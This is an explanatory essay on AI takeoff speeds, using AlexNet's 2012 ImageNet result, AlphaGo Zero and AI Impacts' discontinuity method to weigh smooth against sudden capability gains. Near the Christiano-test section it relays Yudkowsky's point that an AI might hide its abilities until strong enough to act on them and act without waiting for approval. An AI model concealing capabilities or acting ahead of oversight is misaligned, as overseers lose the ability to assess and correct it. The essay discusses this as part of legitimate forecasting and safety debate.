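# What Past Jumps from New AI Methods Imply for Future Jumps in AI Capability

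## The question and the ideas it rests on

In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in which computer programs name the object in a photograph, with an error rate of 16.4%. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%, and the 2012 runner-up had 26.2% (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Is a drop of that size evidence about how AI will advance, or only about one test?

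Beyond ImageNet, programs that learned from data, or from games against themselves, also overtook older programs at the board game Go and at predicting the shapes of proteins. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, counts both as discontinuous improvements. Some writers infer that future AI will come in jumps too. Others think these episodes reveal little about AI as a whole, because each concerned a single task that few people had been working on, or that mattered to few people outside the field. The two camps mostly accept the same scores but disagree about how well they represent progress in the rest of AI.

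### Benchmarks, error rates and ratings

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems from different years. For the ImageNet contest, the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and people sorted them into 1,000 categories. Entrants used more than a million labelled photographs to build their programs, then ran the programs on new photographs whose labels the organisers kept back. A program could offer five labels for each photograph and got credit if any of them matched the official one. The rule allowed several guesses because a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also show an apple, and the official label could have named either fruit. In this contest, the error rate is the share of test photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

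A trend is a line drawn through earlier scores and extended forward. A straight line may be the wrong choice for raw error rates, because they cannot fall below zero and going from 50% to 49% is presumably much easier than going from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, a case study from a research group that looks to the history of technology for clues about AI, puts the 2012 result at three, four or six years of earlier progress, depending on the scale used. The earlier trend consists of only two contests.

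Games need a different yardstick, since a game of Go has no answer key. Players and programs get Elo ratings, which come from their results against one another. The difference between two ratings fixes the result to expect between their holders. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Take a program with a rating 200 points above its opponent's. Here 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76: roughly three points from every four games. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. Elo ratings have no floor or ceiling built in, and a gap of 200 points implies the same expected result between two weak programs as between two strong ones. That makes them easier to extrapolate than error rates. On the other hand, a rating is only ever relative to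 the other players in the pool. It carries no information about how close anyone is to perfect play, or about how useful the skill is.

### Hand-built and learned methods

A hand-built method puts people's knowledge of a task into the program. A learned method has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure changes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Real systems usually mix the two. In the winning ImageNet entry of 2010, engineers designed the features, which are numerical summaries of the patterns in small patches of an image, and the steps that recoded them. Only the last stage, which turned the result into a label, learned from examples. The Toronto network had 60 million parameters and learned from the raw colour values of the pixels, but its makers still had to choose its overall shape.

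A method crossover happens when a new kind of method, usually a learned one, overtakes the established kind on a task. On ImageNet, this happened in 2012. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used networks like Toronto's, and Russakovsky and colleagues write that by 2014 all the top contestants relied on them.

The best-known account of why crossovers keep happening is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that researchers find it satisfying to build their own knowledge into a program, and that doing so helps for a while. But these programs eventually stop improving, and as computation gets steadily cheaper, methods that can use far more of it overtake them. He finds this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The new method doesn't have to rely on learning. The chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997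 used massive search through possible moves and little learning.

A crossover is a change in which method leads, while a jump is a change in how fast the leading score moves. A new method can overtake an old one by half a point and then improve at the old pace, in which case the best score alone would show nothing unusual. Sutton's own examples vary in this respect. He writes that after statistical methods won an early speech recognition competition in the 1970s, the rest of language processing changed over to them "gradually over decades". Determining how abruptly capability rises therefore requires the scores and the earlier trend, not just the history of crossovers.

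### The argument for expecting jumps

Different writers put the case in different ways, but its core needs three premises:

1. When learned methods took over a task, capability on that task rose above its earlier trend.
2. More changes of method of this kind lie ahead.
3. Some of them will fall on capabilities that matter to the world at large.

If all of these premises hold, at least one important capability will rise abruptly at some point. They do not determine how large the rise will be or when it will come.

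Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, drew an inference of this type from Go. His *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, 2017) discusses AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind. ("Foom" is slang for an explosive rise in an AI's abilities.) AlphaGo Zero used no handcrafted features or human games, and it became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted the "sheer speed of capability gain" among the lessons. He also thought the result bore out his view that accumulated human skill in such domains is not very good, so a machine that starts from nothing can pass it quickly.

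In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds the existing arguments for a jump unpersuasive. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can.) But the group would consider jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure people had already been trying to improve. Prior effort matters because a score nobody has tried to raise can shoot up the first time somebody tries.

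The second premise is about the future, and the evidence for it is indirect. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) attributes language models' progress to two components, the base model and the ability to reason in long chains of steps. It credits much of the recent growth to reasoning, which arrived with OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and suggests that gains from it may soon level off. If so, extending the recent growth curve means assuming that new breakthroughs will sustain it. The paper notes that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but that more are not guaranteed. Researchers are also divided. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), some participants saw a fairly clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research, while others saw large obstacles, and one said a "quantum leap" was needed.

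Someone could accept both of these premises and still expect the next surprise to be in something as harmless as Go. The third premise rules this out, and its defenders mostly base it on their view of what intelligence is. Yudkowsky compares transformative AI to the first aeroplane that could fly, which the Wright brothers did not build by making a failed design four times as large. He expects somebody to discover how to make machines truly intelligent, and expects that discovery to apply to a great many tasks at once. A more modest version of the premise doesn't require a single great discovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that specific capabilities can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. Its example is that models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. It raises the concern that a strategically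 important ability might appear in the same way, but adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

### The argument for expecting smooth progress

The rival argument also has three premises:

1. The past jumps fell on measures that were narrow, or that few people had been trying to improve.
2. Broad measures with heavy funding behind them moved smoothly.
3. Future AI will be broad and heavily funded.

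From these it follows that the jumps of the past are a poor guide, and that the smooth curves are the ones to extend.

The "or" in the first premise matters because a measure can be narrow without being neglected, and the two faults have different consequences. A rise in Go strength is narrow because a Go program is of little use for anything else. A measure is neglected if little effort went into it beforehand. ImageNet arguably qualifies, since Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that the dataset drew little attention for the first couple of years after its release in 2009. Someone can therefore explain away a jump by calling the measure either narrow or neglected, and anyone using the jump as evidence has to answer both objections.

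The usual reason for expecting money and attention to make progress smoother comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the main defender of the gradual picture. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself. Where many people are trying, somebody will make the worse version first, and it will already do much of what the better one does. By the time the better one appears, the world has absorbed most of the change. Where few people are trying, nobody builds the intermediate versions, and the first serious attempt can skip them. Christiano thinks this happened with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that preceded AlphaGo Zero, because too few people cared about the problem to build the intermediate versions. He expects far fewer such jumps once AI attracts investment on the scale of trillions of dollars.

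AI Impacts adds an economic argument. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might well jump, but buyers would pay nearly a hundred times more for the better gun, so value for money would hardly change. If this is right, the measures people care about most should improve more smoothly than the technical measures underlying them. AI Impacts describes the argument as theoretical and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

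For language models, the second premise relies on the smooth trend linking capability to the resources used in training. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) states that model capability has improved predictably with computation and data for six years, and calls the trend "steady rather than sudden, so institutions can plan for it". The paper does not rule out a plateau. It also notes that the improvement is uneven, and that a model can beat experts at one task and fail at a closely related one.

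Both arguments could have some true premises, since overall performance could rise steadily while particular skills jump. The dispute would then be about which kind of measure tracks the effects people worry about. The most informative cases are changes of method on a broad, well-funded measure, because the two arguments imply different results there. Image recognition in 2012 was hardly such a case, but the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 comes much closer.

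### Takeoff, and what depends on the answer

Writers on AI use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI with modest effects on the world to AI that transforms it. Some use it more narrowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses "takeoff" only for how quickly capabilities improve, and "diffusion" for how quickly those capabilities change the economy once they exist. The narrower usage is useful because modest improvements that businesses adopt quickly could transform an economy without a leap in capabilities.

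The two views often called slow and fast takeoff differ mainly over the shape of the path, not the dates. A gradual takeoff can begin early and finish soon. The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that these labels lead people to confuse smoothness with timelines, and that "smooth" and "sharp" are better terms. Christiano, whose position is the leading example of the gradualist view, expects slightly weaker systems with nearly as much effect to precede transformative AI. Yudkowsky holds the discontinuity view, which is that AI's capability or its effects will leap past a threshold with little visible progress toward it beforehand.

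How people should prepare depends heavily on which of them is right. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a smooth takeoff, it becomes obvious that a transformation is under way before the situation turns desperate, and developers can test AIs a little below human level to see how they respond. In a sharp takeoff, transformative AI might arrive while conventional opinion still places it thirty years away, and researchers would need to have their safety methods ready without having tried them on anything similar. The type of takeoff also affects who holds power. No single developer controls the outcome when many rivals are only slightly behind, but a big enough jump could give its maker a lead that nobody can contest. AI Impacts thinks such a lead arguably requires a large discontinuity. Yudkowsky saw AlphaGo Zero as a small instance of one laboratory pulling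 ahead. He wrote in the MIRI post that, to the extent that no other company could build the same program, either Google had chips that were not generally available, or DeepMind had expertise that others lacked, or both.

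## What counts as a discontinuity

Whether a rise in a score counts as a jump depends on what earlier scores gave people reason to expect. AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years ahead of the previous trend the result arrived. The group devised this measure for technology in general, so it can be used to compare advances as different as a Go program and a warship.

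### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the calculation. A researcher lists the record values of some metric by date and, for each new record, works out the past rate of progress. This is the average rate between the previous record and some earlier starting point, not a line of best fit. Dividing the new gain by that rate turns it into years of progress, and the researcher then subtracts the years that actually passed:

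years early = (new value − last value) / past rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric is at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the development is 95 years early.

If a metric grows by a steady percentage, the same calculation works on its logarithm. Suppose a metric has doubled every ten years and then goes from 100 to 800 in five years. That is three doublings, which would have taken 30 years at the earlier rate, so the result is 25 years early.

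Researchers have to judge which kind of trend the data follow, and their choice can greatly change how early a new value appears to be. For example, if a metric stood at 100, 200 and 400 at ten-year intervals and reached 1,600 five years later, the last value would be 15 years early on an exponential trend but 75 years early on a straight line from the first value to the third. AI Impacts assumes a linear or exponential trend unless the data very clearly follow some other curve, and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases.

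AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a jump moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at previous rates, and large if it equals at least 100. These cut-offs are conventions, and AI Impacts doesn't always follow them. In its discussion of AGI, it calls a 2007 rise in computer chess performance a "discontinuity", though the rise was equal to only a bit over five years of progress.

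The cut-offs are also much harder to reach in a fast-moving field. Ten extra years of progress is a gain of about 10% for a metric that improves by 1% a year, but a factor of about a thousand for one that doubles every year. An AI score could therefore jump by enough to surprise researchers and still fall short of the ten-year cut-off.

The figure in years is calculated as if the past trend were known exactly, which it rarely is. So researchers also judge whether the earlier data were regular enough that the new point lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of them. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity robust if it passes this test, which has no formula. The calculation needs only two earlier points, but a line through two points always fits perfectly, so it doesn't show how much the metric normally varies. The ImageNet trend before 2012 has this weakness.

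Subtracting the elapsed time can also give odd results when progress has stalled. Suppose the metric in AI Impacts' example had stayed at 600 for a hundred years before it went to 800. The old trend would have reached 800 by then anyway, so the advance would be zero years early, even though people at the time would surely have called it a leap.

### Jumps, changes of slope and fast growth

People use "discontinuity" for several things that have different consequences for forecasting. The invented series below show three of them.

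| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| Change of slope | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Fast but continuous growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 | 1,280 |

A level jump is a one-off rise, after which progress returns to its old rate. In the first series, the metric gains 42 units in year 5, which is 21 years of progress at the usual 2 units a year, so it reaches that level 20 years early. It then goes back to gaining 2 units a year. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, is an extreme real example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) describes it as about six times larger by volume than any other ship of its day, and other ships apparently took more than forty years to exceed its length.

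A change of slope is a lasting change in the rate of progress. In the second series, the rate rises from 2 units a year to 8. The first fast year brings as much progress as four years at the old rate, which puts the metric three years ahead of the old trend. No later year adds a larger jump, so none comes near the ten-year cut-off. Yet by year 8 the metric is at 48, double the 24 it would have reached on the old trend, and its lead is still growing.

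Something like this happened to the land speed record. AI Impacts found that shortly after the first jet-propelled vehicle, the record's average gain rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. However, no single record came more than ten years ahead of a linear trend through all the records. Jumps of 12 to 25 years appear only if the researcher divides the history into several separate linear trends.

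The difference matters for forecasts. Suppose something important happens when the metric reaches 100. The old trend would get there in year 46, the series with the level jump in year 26, and the series with the change of slope around the middle of year 14, although no single year in that last series looked remarkable.

A jump and a faster trend can also come together. Superconductors are materials that carry electricity without resistance, mostly at very low temperatures. One that researchers found in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in the maximum temperature at which superconductors work, and the rate of progress then rose from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year. Nobody can know at the time of such a discovery whether the old rate will return. AI Impacts assumes that a faster trend has started only after two jumps in a row.

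The third series doubles every year. Each value is exactly on an exponential trend, so each is zero years early, even though year 8 adds as many units as the metric had reached by year 7. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden steps at the millimetre scale but is still too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

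An AI that helps to build better AI might also produce a curve like this. AI Impacts notes that such a feedback loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. But if the growth rate rose far enough and soon enough, people living through it would hardly be able to tell it from a discontinuity.

Surprise differs from discontinuity because it depends on the forecasters as well as the trend. Anyone who watched the *Great Eastern* being built could have predicted that its launch would advance the record by several hundred years' worth of progress. Conversely, a smooth curve can surprise people who aren't watching it or don't know what it means. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose "effective IQ" triples every year. Somebody publishes an obscure paper in the year it goes from 5 to 15,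 and society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. People only later identify the metric on which both years' progress was the same.

### Cases that strain the definition

The Royal Navy's largest warships show how much can depend on the assumed curve. AI Impacts used an old measure of cargo capacity, which shipbuilders calculated from a ship's length and width, and treated its growth as linear until 1804 and exponential afterwards. Eleven ships between 1701 and 1867 were at least ten years ahead of this trend. HMS *Warrior*, one of the first two warships with an iron hull and armour plating, was the furthest ahead, at 77 years. It measured 6,039 tons in 1860, while the previous year's record-holder measured 4,116. The jump also appears in data on the ships' weight, but there it is 59 years.

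But the tonnage also fits a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever more steeply until it becomes infinite at a definite date. The formula is

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

where c and d are constants. If this is right, 1/tonnage³ should fall in a straight line, and it roughly does. Against this curve, no warship was more than ten years early, and *Warrior* was nine.

Part of this result is an artefact. The hyperbola becomes infinite in about 1869, so it predicts that ships of every size will exist by then, and no ship can be ahead of it by more than the time left until that date. *Warrior* could not have scored much more than nine years, however large it was. The *Great Eastern* is 416 years early on the exponential trend but only 11 years early on the hyperbola, which is the most that the curve allows.

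This limit can't explain away the earlier jumps, though. The *Ville de Paris* of 1795 was 31 years early on the usual reading, and 74 years remained before the curve became infinite. AI Impacts also found no dramatically new technology in that ship, or in two later ones that were 25 and 41 years early. That makes a breakthrough a less plausible explanation. Ship size was probably accelerating all along, and the linear and exponential trends were too slow. The hyperbola also failed soon afterwards, since ships did not become infinitely large. A jump is more credible if it still shows up against every curve that fitted the earlier data reasonably well, and most of the warship jumps do not.

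Metrics that start at zero cause a different problem. AI Impacts' example is the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production. Because the past rate was zero, the formula divides by zero and gives a jump of infinitely many years. Every new product causes such a jump in some metric, and AI Impacts deals with these cases separately.

Some people think this exclusion hides the very kind of jump that AGI might cause. A technology can "start high" on a new metric, as the first aeroplane did when it was 40 feet wide and nobody had to build up to that width from tiny aeroplanes. The first AGI might start high on a metric that matters. AI Impacts replies that if the new ability were important, some broader measure that people were already improving would jump as well. For example, an AI with a revolutionary new trait should cause a jump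 in the ability to turn resources into profit, which was already above zero. The reply seems right for most inventions, but it assumes that there are always earlier, worse ways of reaching important goals. AI Impacts says a counterexample would make it take the objection more seriously.

Missing records can also make progress look discontinuous. Eli Whitney's 1793 cotton gin, which separated cotton from its seeds, was 10 to 25 years ahead of the previous trend by AI Impacts' estimate. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each seem to have been over a thousand years ahead, but the group suspects that it doesn't know about the machines that came before them. A gap in the records doesn't distort the result if progress was steady, because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time. But if progress sped up during the gap, the calculation attributes all of the extra progress to the next known machine.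 AI Impacts excludes a point from its count if it expects that earlier data are missing.

Incomplete data can be enough to identify a discontinuity if they limit how steep the earlier trend could have been. AI Impacts has no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, but it knows that the biggest ship in the world three years before the *Great Eastern* was only slightly bigger than the largest warships. Ships in general therefore can't have been growing much faster than warships, and the *Great Eastern* was far ahead of either trend.

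### Jumps to advanced AI and jumps from it

A discontinuity, or trend break, is a departure from the earlier curve. Even measuring one well doesn't establhow steep the curve is or how long the whole process takes. The rate of progress is the steepness of the curve, with or without a break, and calendar time is how many months or years people have between one stage and the next. A smooth trend could pass through every stage in a few months, while a big jump on a slow trend might be followed by decades of little change.

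The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies takeoffs by calendar time alone. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports that he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These durations matter most for whether governments and researchers can react in time. Even on a smooth path, a few months of secrecy could give one developer a head start. A discontinuity well before AGI might help by alerting people while they can still act.

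It also matters whether a discontinuity leads to AGI or follows it. Ben Garfinkel's *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) gives the names "sudden emergence" and "explosive aftermath" to two hypotheses that people often conflate as "hard takeoff". Issawiki, an online wiki, defines sudden emergence as a period of mostly inconsequential systems followed by a sudden jump to extremely capable ones (*Sudden emergence*). It defines explosive aftermath as extremely rapid improvement in AI, up to superintelligence, once the first highly capable system exists (*Explosive aftermath*).

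A sudden jump to human-level AI and explosive improvement afterward could each happen without the other. AI might approach human ability over many years, with large effects along the way, and then improve explosively once it can do its own research. Or a single discovery might turn weak systems into a human-level one that then improves slowly because computer chips are scarce.

The past successes of learned methods are mainly evidence about sudden emergence, because they show what can happen when people find a better method. They provide much less evidence about an explosive aftermath. The usual argument for such an aftermath depends on AI improving AI, but people designed the successors to the network that won ImageNet in 2012.

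Yudkowsky expects both. Christiano accepts that powerful AI will help to develop better AI and that this will lead to runaway growth. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his reply that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so he expects the beginning of the runaway growth to be visible.

### Christiano's test, and why benchmarks can disagree with it

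Christiano prefers to define a slow takeoff by its effect on the economy, as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

Suppose output in successive years is 100, 110, 125, 150, 200 and 400. It doubles over the first four years and again in the fifth, so the takeoff is slow. If output is instead 100, 103, 106, 109, 113 and 226, it doubles in the fifth year without first having doubled over four years, so the takeoff is fast. The test depends on the order of the doublings, so it doesn't require choosing a trend line.

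AI Impacts looked for past cases in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found a clear case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this standard, a fast takeoff would be nearly unprecedented, although economic estimates for the Stone Age deserve considerable caution.

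A benchmark can jump without affecting the result of Christiano's test, since no improvement at Go, however large, will double world output. Even perfectly smooth progress in AI could produce a fast takeoff by this test. The LessWrong post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* explains that AI may make up such a small part of the economy that its growth hardly affects the total until just before it becomes transformative.

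Whether that happens depends on how fast AI's output grows, as a commenter on the post showed with a simple model. Assume that AI can fully substitute for human workers, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only about 1% of human output, so AI alone nearly doubled the total over those four years. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest of the doubling, so the takeoff is slow.

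If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, because the total then rises from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output. Over the previous four years, AI has added about 12% to the total, and ordinary growth at today's rate adds perhaps another 12%. Together these fall far short of a doubling, so the takeoff is fast, even though AI output has followed an exact exponential curve and is never ahead of its trend by AI Impacts' measure.

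Yudkowsky gives two more reasons to distrust economic output as a guide to AI capability. Governments may be slow to approve useful AI products, such as self-driving cars, while a dangerous AI would not wait for approval. An AI might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act on them. In either case, the economy could look normal while capability rose steeply.

Even when both measures use world output, the same events can be classified in opposite ways under the two measures. Suppose output has been doubling every 25 years and then doubles in four, as Christiano expects in a slow takeoff. A researcher with figures only for the start and end of those four years would find 25 years of progress in four. Output would have reached that level 21 years early, which is a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' cut-offs. With annual figures, the first year of faster growth would be only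 about five years early, too little to count as a discontinuity.

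## How large the 2012 drop in image recognition error was

Measuring the 2012 drop in years requires only the contest's winning errors for 2010 to 2012, but deciding what kind of change it was also requires the results for 2013 to 2015. The table gives the winner's error for each year under the contest's five-guess rule, known as the top-5 error. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues, who compare only entries that used the training photographs the organisers supplied. The 2015 figure comes from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which describes that year's winner, the network ResNet.

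| Year | Winner | Error (%) | Fall in points | Fall in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8 | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 9.4 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7 | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7 | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 0.63 |

The last column uses natural logarithms to measure proportional change. A fall of 0.69 means the error halved, whether from 28% to 14% or from 4% to 2%.

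The 2012 runner-up, a University of Tokyo team that used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, and the next three teams had errors between 27.0% and 29.6%. Chance explains almost none of the Toronto program's lead. When Russakovsky and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test photographs to see how much the scores would vary, the top two scores moved by only about half a point either way. The Toronto program beat the runner-up in nearly every category, according to ImageNet's own analysis of the results. It also won the contest's other main task, in which a program had to mark where the object was as well as name it, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for the next team.

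Writers quote either 15.3% or 16.4% as the error of the winning program, AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered in the contest as SuperVision. ImageNet's official results list both figures because the team submitted more than one version. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) explains that the 16.4% version averaged the predictions of five networks trained only on the contest's photographs. The 15.3% version added two networks that were first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of about 15 million photographs. The paper's abstract gives the lower figure, but 16.4% is fairer to compare with the other winners in the table.

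### Three, four or six years early

AI Impacts applied its usual formula for years early, with one year of elapsed time to subtract. On the raw error rate, the gain was 25.8 − 16.4 = 9.4 points and the past rate was 28.2 − 25.8 = 2.4 points a year:

9.4 / 2.4 − 1 = 2.9 years early

On the logarithm of the error, the calculation compares proportional falls. (AI Impacts used logarithms to base 2, but the base cancels out.)

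ln(25.8/16.4) / ln(28.2/25.8) − 1 = 0.453 / 0.089 − 1 = 4.1 years early

The third scale is one divided by the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program labels for each mistake it makes. That number went from 3.55 in 2010 to 3.88 in 2011 and 6.10 in 2012:

(6.10 − 3.88) / (3.88 − 3.55) − 1 = 2.22 / 0.33 − 1 = 5.7 years early

These round to the three, four and six years that AI Impacts reports. The group considers the second and third scales more plausible than the first. All three results are below its ten-year cut-off for a moderate discontinuity. Using AlexNet's other score, 15.3%, would give about three, five and seven years, which are also below the cut-off.

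The past rate matters much more, and it rests on a single interval between two contests. AI Impacts calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". Suppose the 2011 error is still 25.8%, but the winning error had been falling by 1 point a year, or by 4, instead of 2.4. The same formula then gives these results:

| Earlier rate (points a year) | Years early, raw error | Years early, log error | Years early, inverse error |
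|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 2.4 (actual) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

AlexNet is a moderate discontinuity on the two scales that AI Impacts prefers if we assume the slow rate of progress, but it is barely ahead of the trend if we assume the fast rate.

Both rates are plausible. The error of the best hand-built entry fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 26.2% in 2012, or about 1 point a year. But the Xerox team that won in 2011 had come second in 2010 with an error of 33.6%, so it improved by 7.8 points in a year. The past rate therefore depends heavily on NEC's decision to enter in 2010. Without NEC, Xerox would have won both contests, the past rate would have been 7.8 points a year, and AlexNet would have been less than three months ahead of the trend in raw error.

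The test also changed from year to year. The organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, and in 2012 swapped 90 more for dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. This may have made the 2012 contest harder. Xerox and its French partner INRIA reported that their new training method did about 2% better than the previous year's on practice photographs, yet Xerox's contest error rose from 25.8% to 27.1%. If the test did get harder, the table understates AlexNet's gain.

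Krizhevsky and colleagues also ran their network on the 2010 test photographs, which provides a check on this. The 2010 winner's error on those photographs was 28.2%, the best published result before theirs was 25.7%, and theirs was 17.0%. If each result is treated as coming a year after the one before, the network was about two and a half years ahead of the trend on raw error, three and a half on log error and five on inverse error. These leads are slightly smaller than in the 2012 contest, so the new categories can't have created the jump.

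A longer history would help more than any of these adjustments, but there isn't a comparable one. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had been running since 2005, but in 2010 it had only 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 photographs, so its scores can't simply be joined to ImageNet's.

### The faster rate after 2012

A one-time drop in error and the start of a faster decline look the same in the year they happen. If AlexNet had caused only a one-time drop, the winning error would have gone back to falling by about 9% a year, as it did between 2010 and 2011, and would have reached 12.6% in 2015. It actually fell to 3.6% by that year.

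On the log scale, the error fell by 0.09 in the year before AlexNet's rival methods had to face it, and afterwards by

ln(16.4/3.57) / 3 = 1.52 / 3 = 0.51 a year

This is nearly six times the earlier rate, and it means the error was cut by about 40% every year. The fall in 2012, AlexNet's year, was 0.45, slightly below that average, and the falls in 2014 and 2015 were both larger. So on this scale, 2012 was the first year of a much faster trend and hardly a jump at all.

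The lead over the old trend therefore kept growing. At the 2010–2011 rate of improvement, the winning error would have reached ResNet's level around 2033, so by 2015 the field was about 18 years ahead of the old trend. No single year added more than about six years to that lead, so a search for single jumps of ten years or more would miss this progress entirely.

This conclusion also depends on the scale. In raw points, error fell by an average of 4.3 a year after 2012, less than double the earlier 2.4, and the 9.4-point fall in 2012 was by far the largest in the series. On this scale, the record looks like a jump followed by a modest speed-up. The log scale seems the better guide here, because yearly falls in raw error were bound to shrink, with fewer than four points left to remove by 2015.

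The weakness of the early trend makes it hard to say how many years early AlexNet was, but it is still fairly safe to say that progress sped up. The 2010 winner would have needed an error of about 43% for the rate before AlexNet to equal the rate after it. Even in the hypothetical history without NEC, the earlier fall is 0.26 a year, about half the later one.

It is less clear how much of the speed-up came from the method itself, because more people also took part. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, there were 24 teams in 2013, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined, and 36 in 2014. Their improvements on AlexNet were separate pieces of work, such as the ResNet design, which made it possible to train a network of 152 layers. More researchers might also have sped up progress on the hand-built methods, though there is little sign of this in the 2012 results.

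Between 2012 and 2015, programs went from casual to practised human performance, which would have taken about fifteen years at the 2010–2011 rate. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five untrained people try the task, and their median error was 19%. AlexNet was the first entry to beat that. The better of two people who had practised on the categories had an error of 5.1%, which ResNet beat in 2015. Progress then slowed, at least in the data up to 2020. The human samples are tiny, and most people don't care about being good at some of the task, such as naming 120 breeds of dog.

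### What AlexNet changed

AlexNet was a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole image and so has far fewer connections to learn than an ordinary network of similar size. The idea was old. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that researchers widely studied networks with many layers in the 1980s, but the results were disappointing because the networks needed far more labelled data and computing power than anyone had. Graphics processors, chips originally designed to draw images on a screen, supplied the computing power, and two of them trained each network in five to six days. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, when most earlier collections had tens of thousands. Computing power was the most predictable ingredient, since it had been getting cheaper for decades. The data arrived in one large step, because one group took on the labelling,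 but ImageNet had been public since 2009. Outsiders could hardly have predicted that the old idea would start to outperform other methods at this particular scale. AlexNet also needed some newer techniques, such as dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each step of training so that the network doesn't just memorise its examples. After AlexNet's success, the next steps were easier to foresee. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that their experiments suggested that simply waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets would improve the results.

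### What each side can take from it

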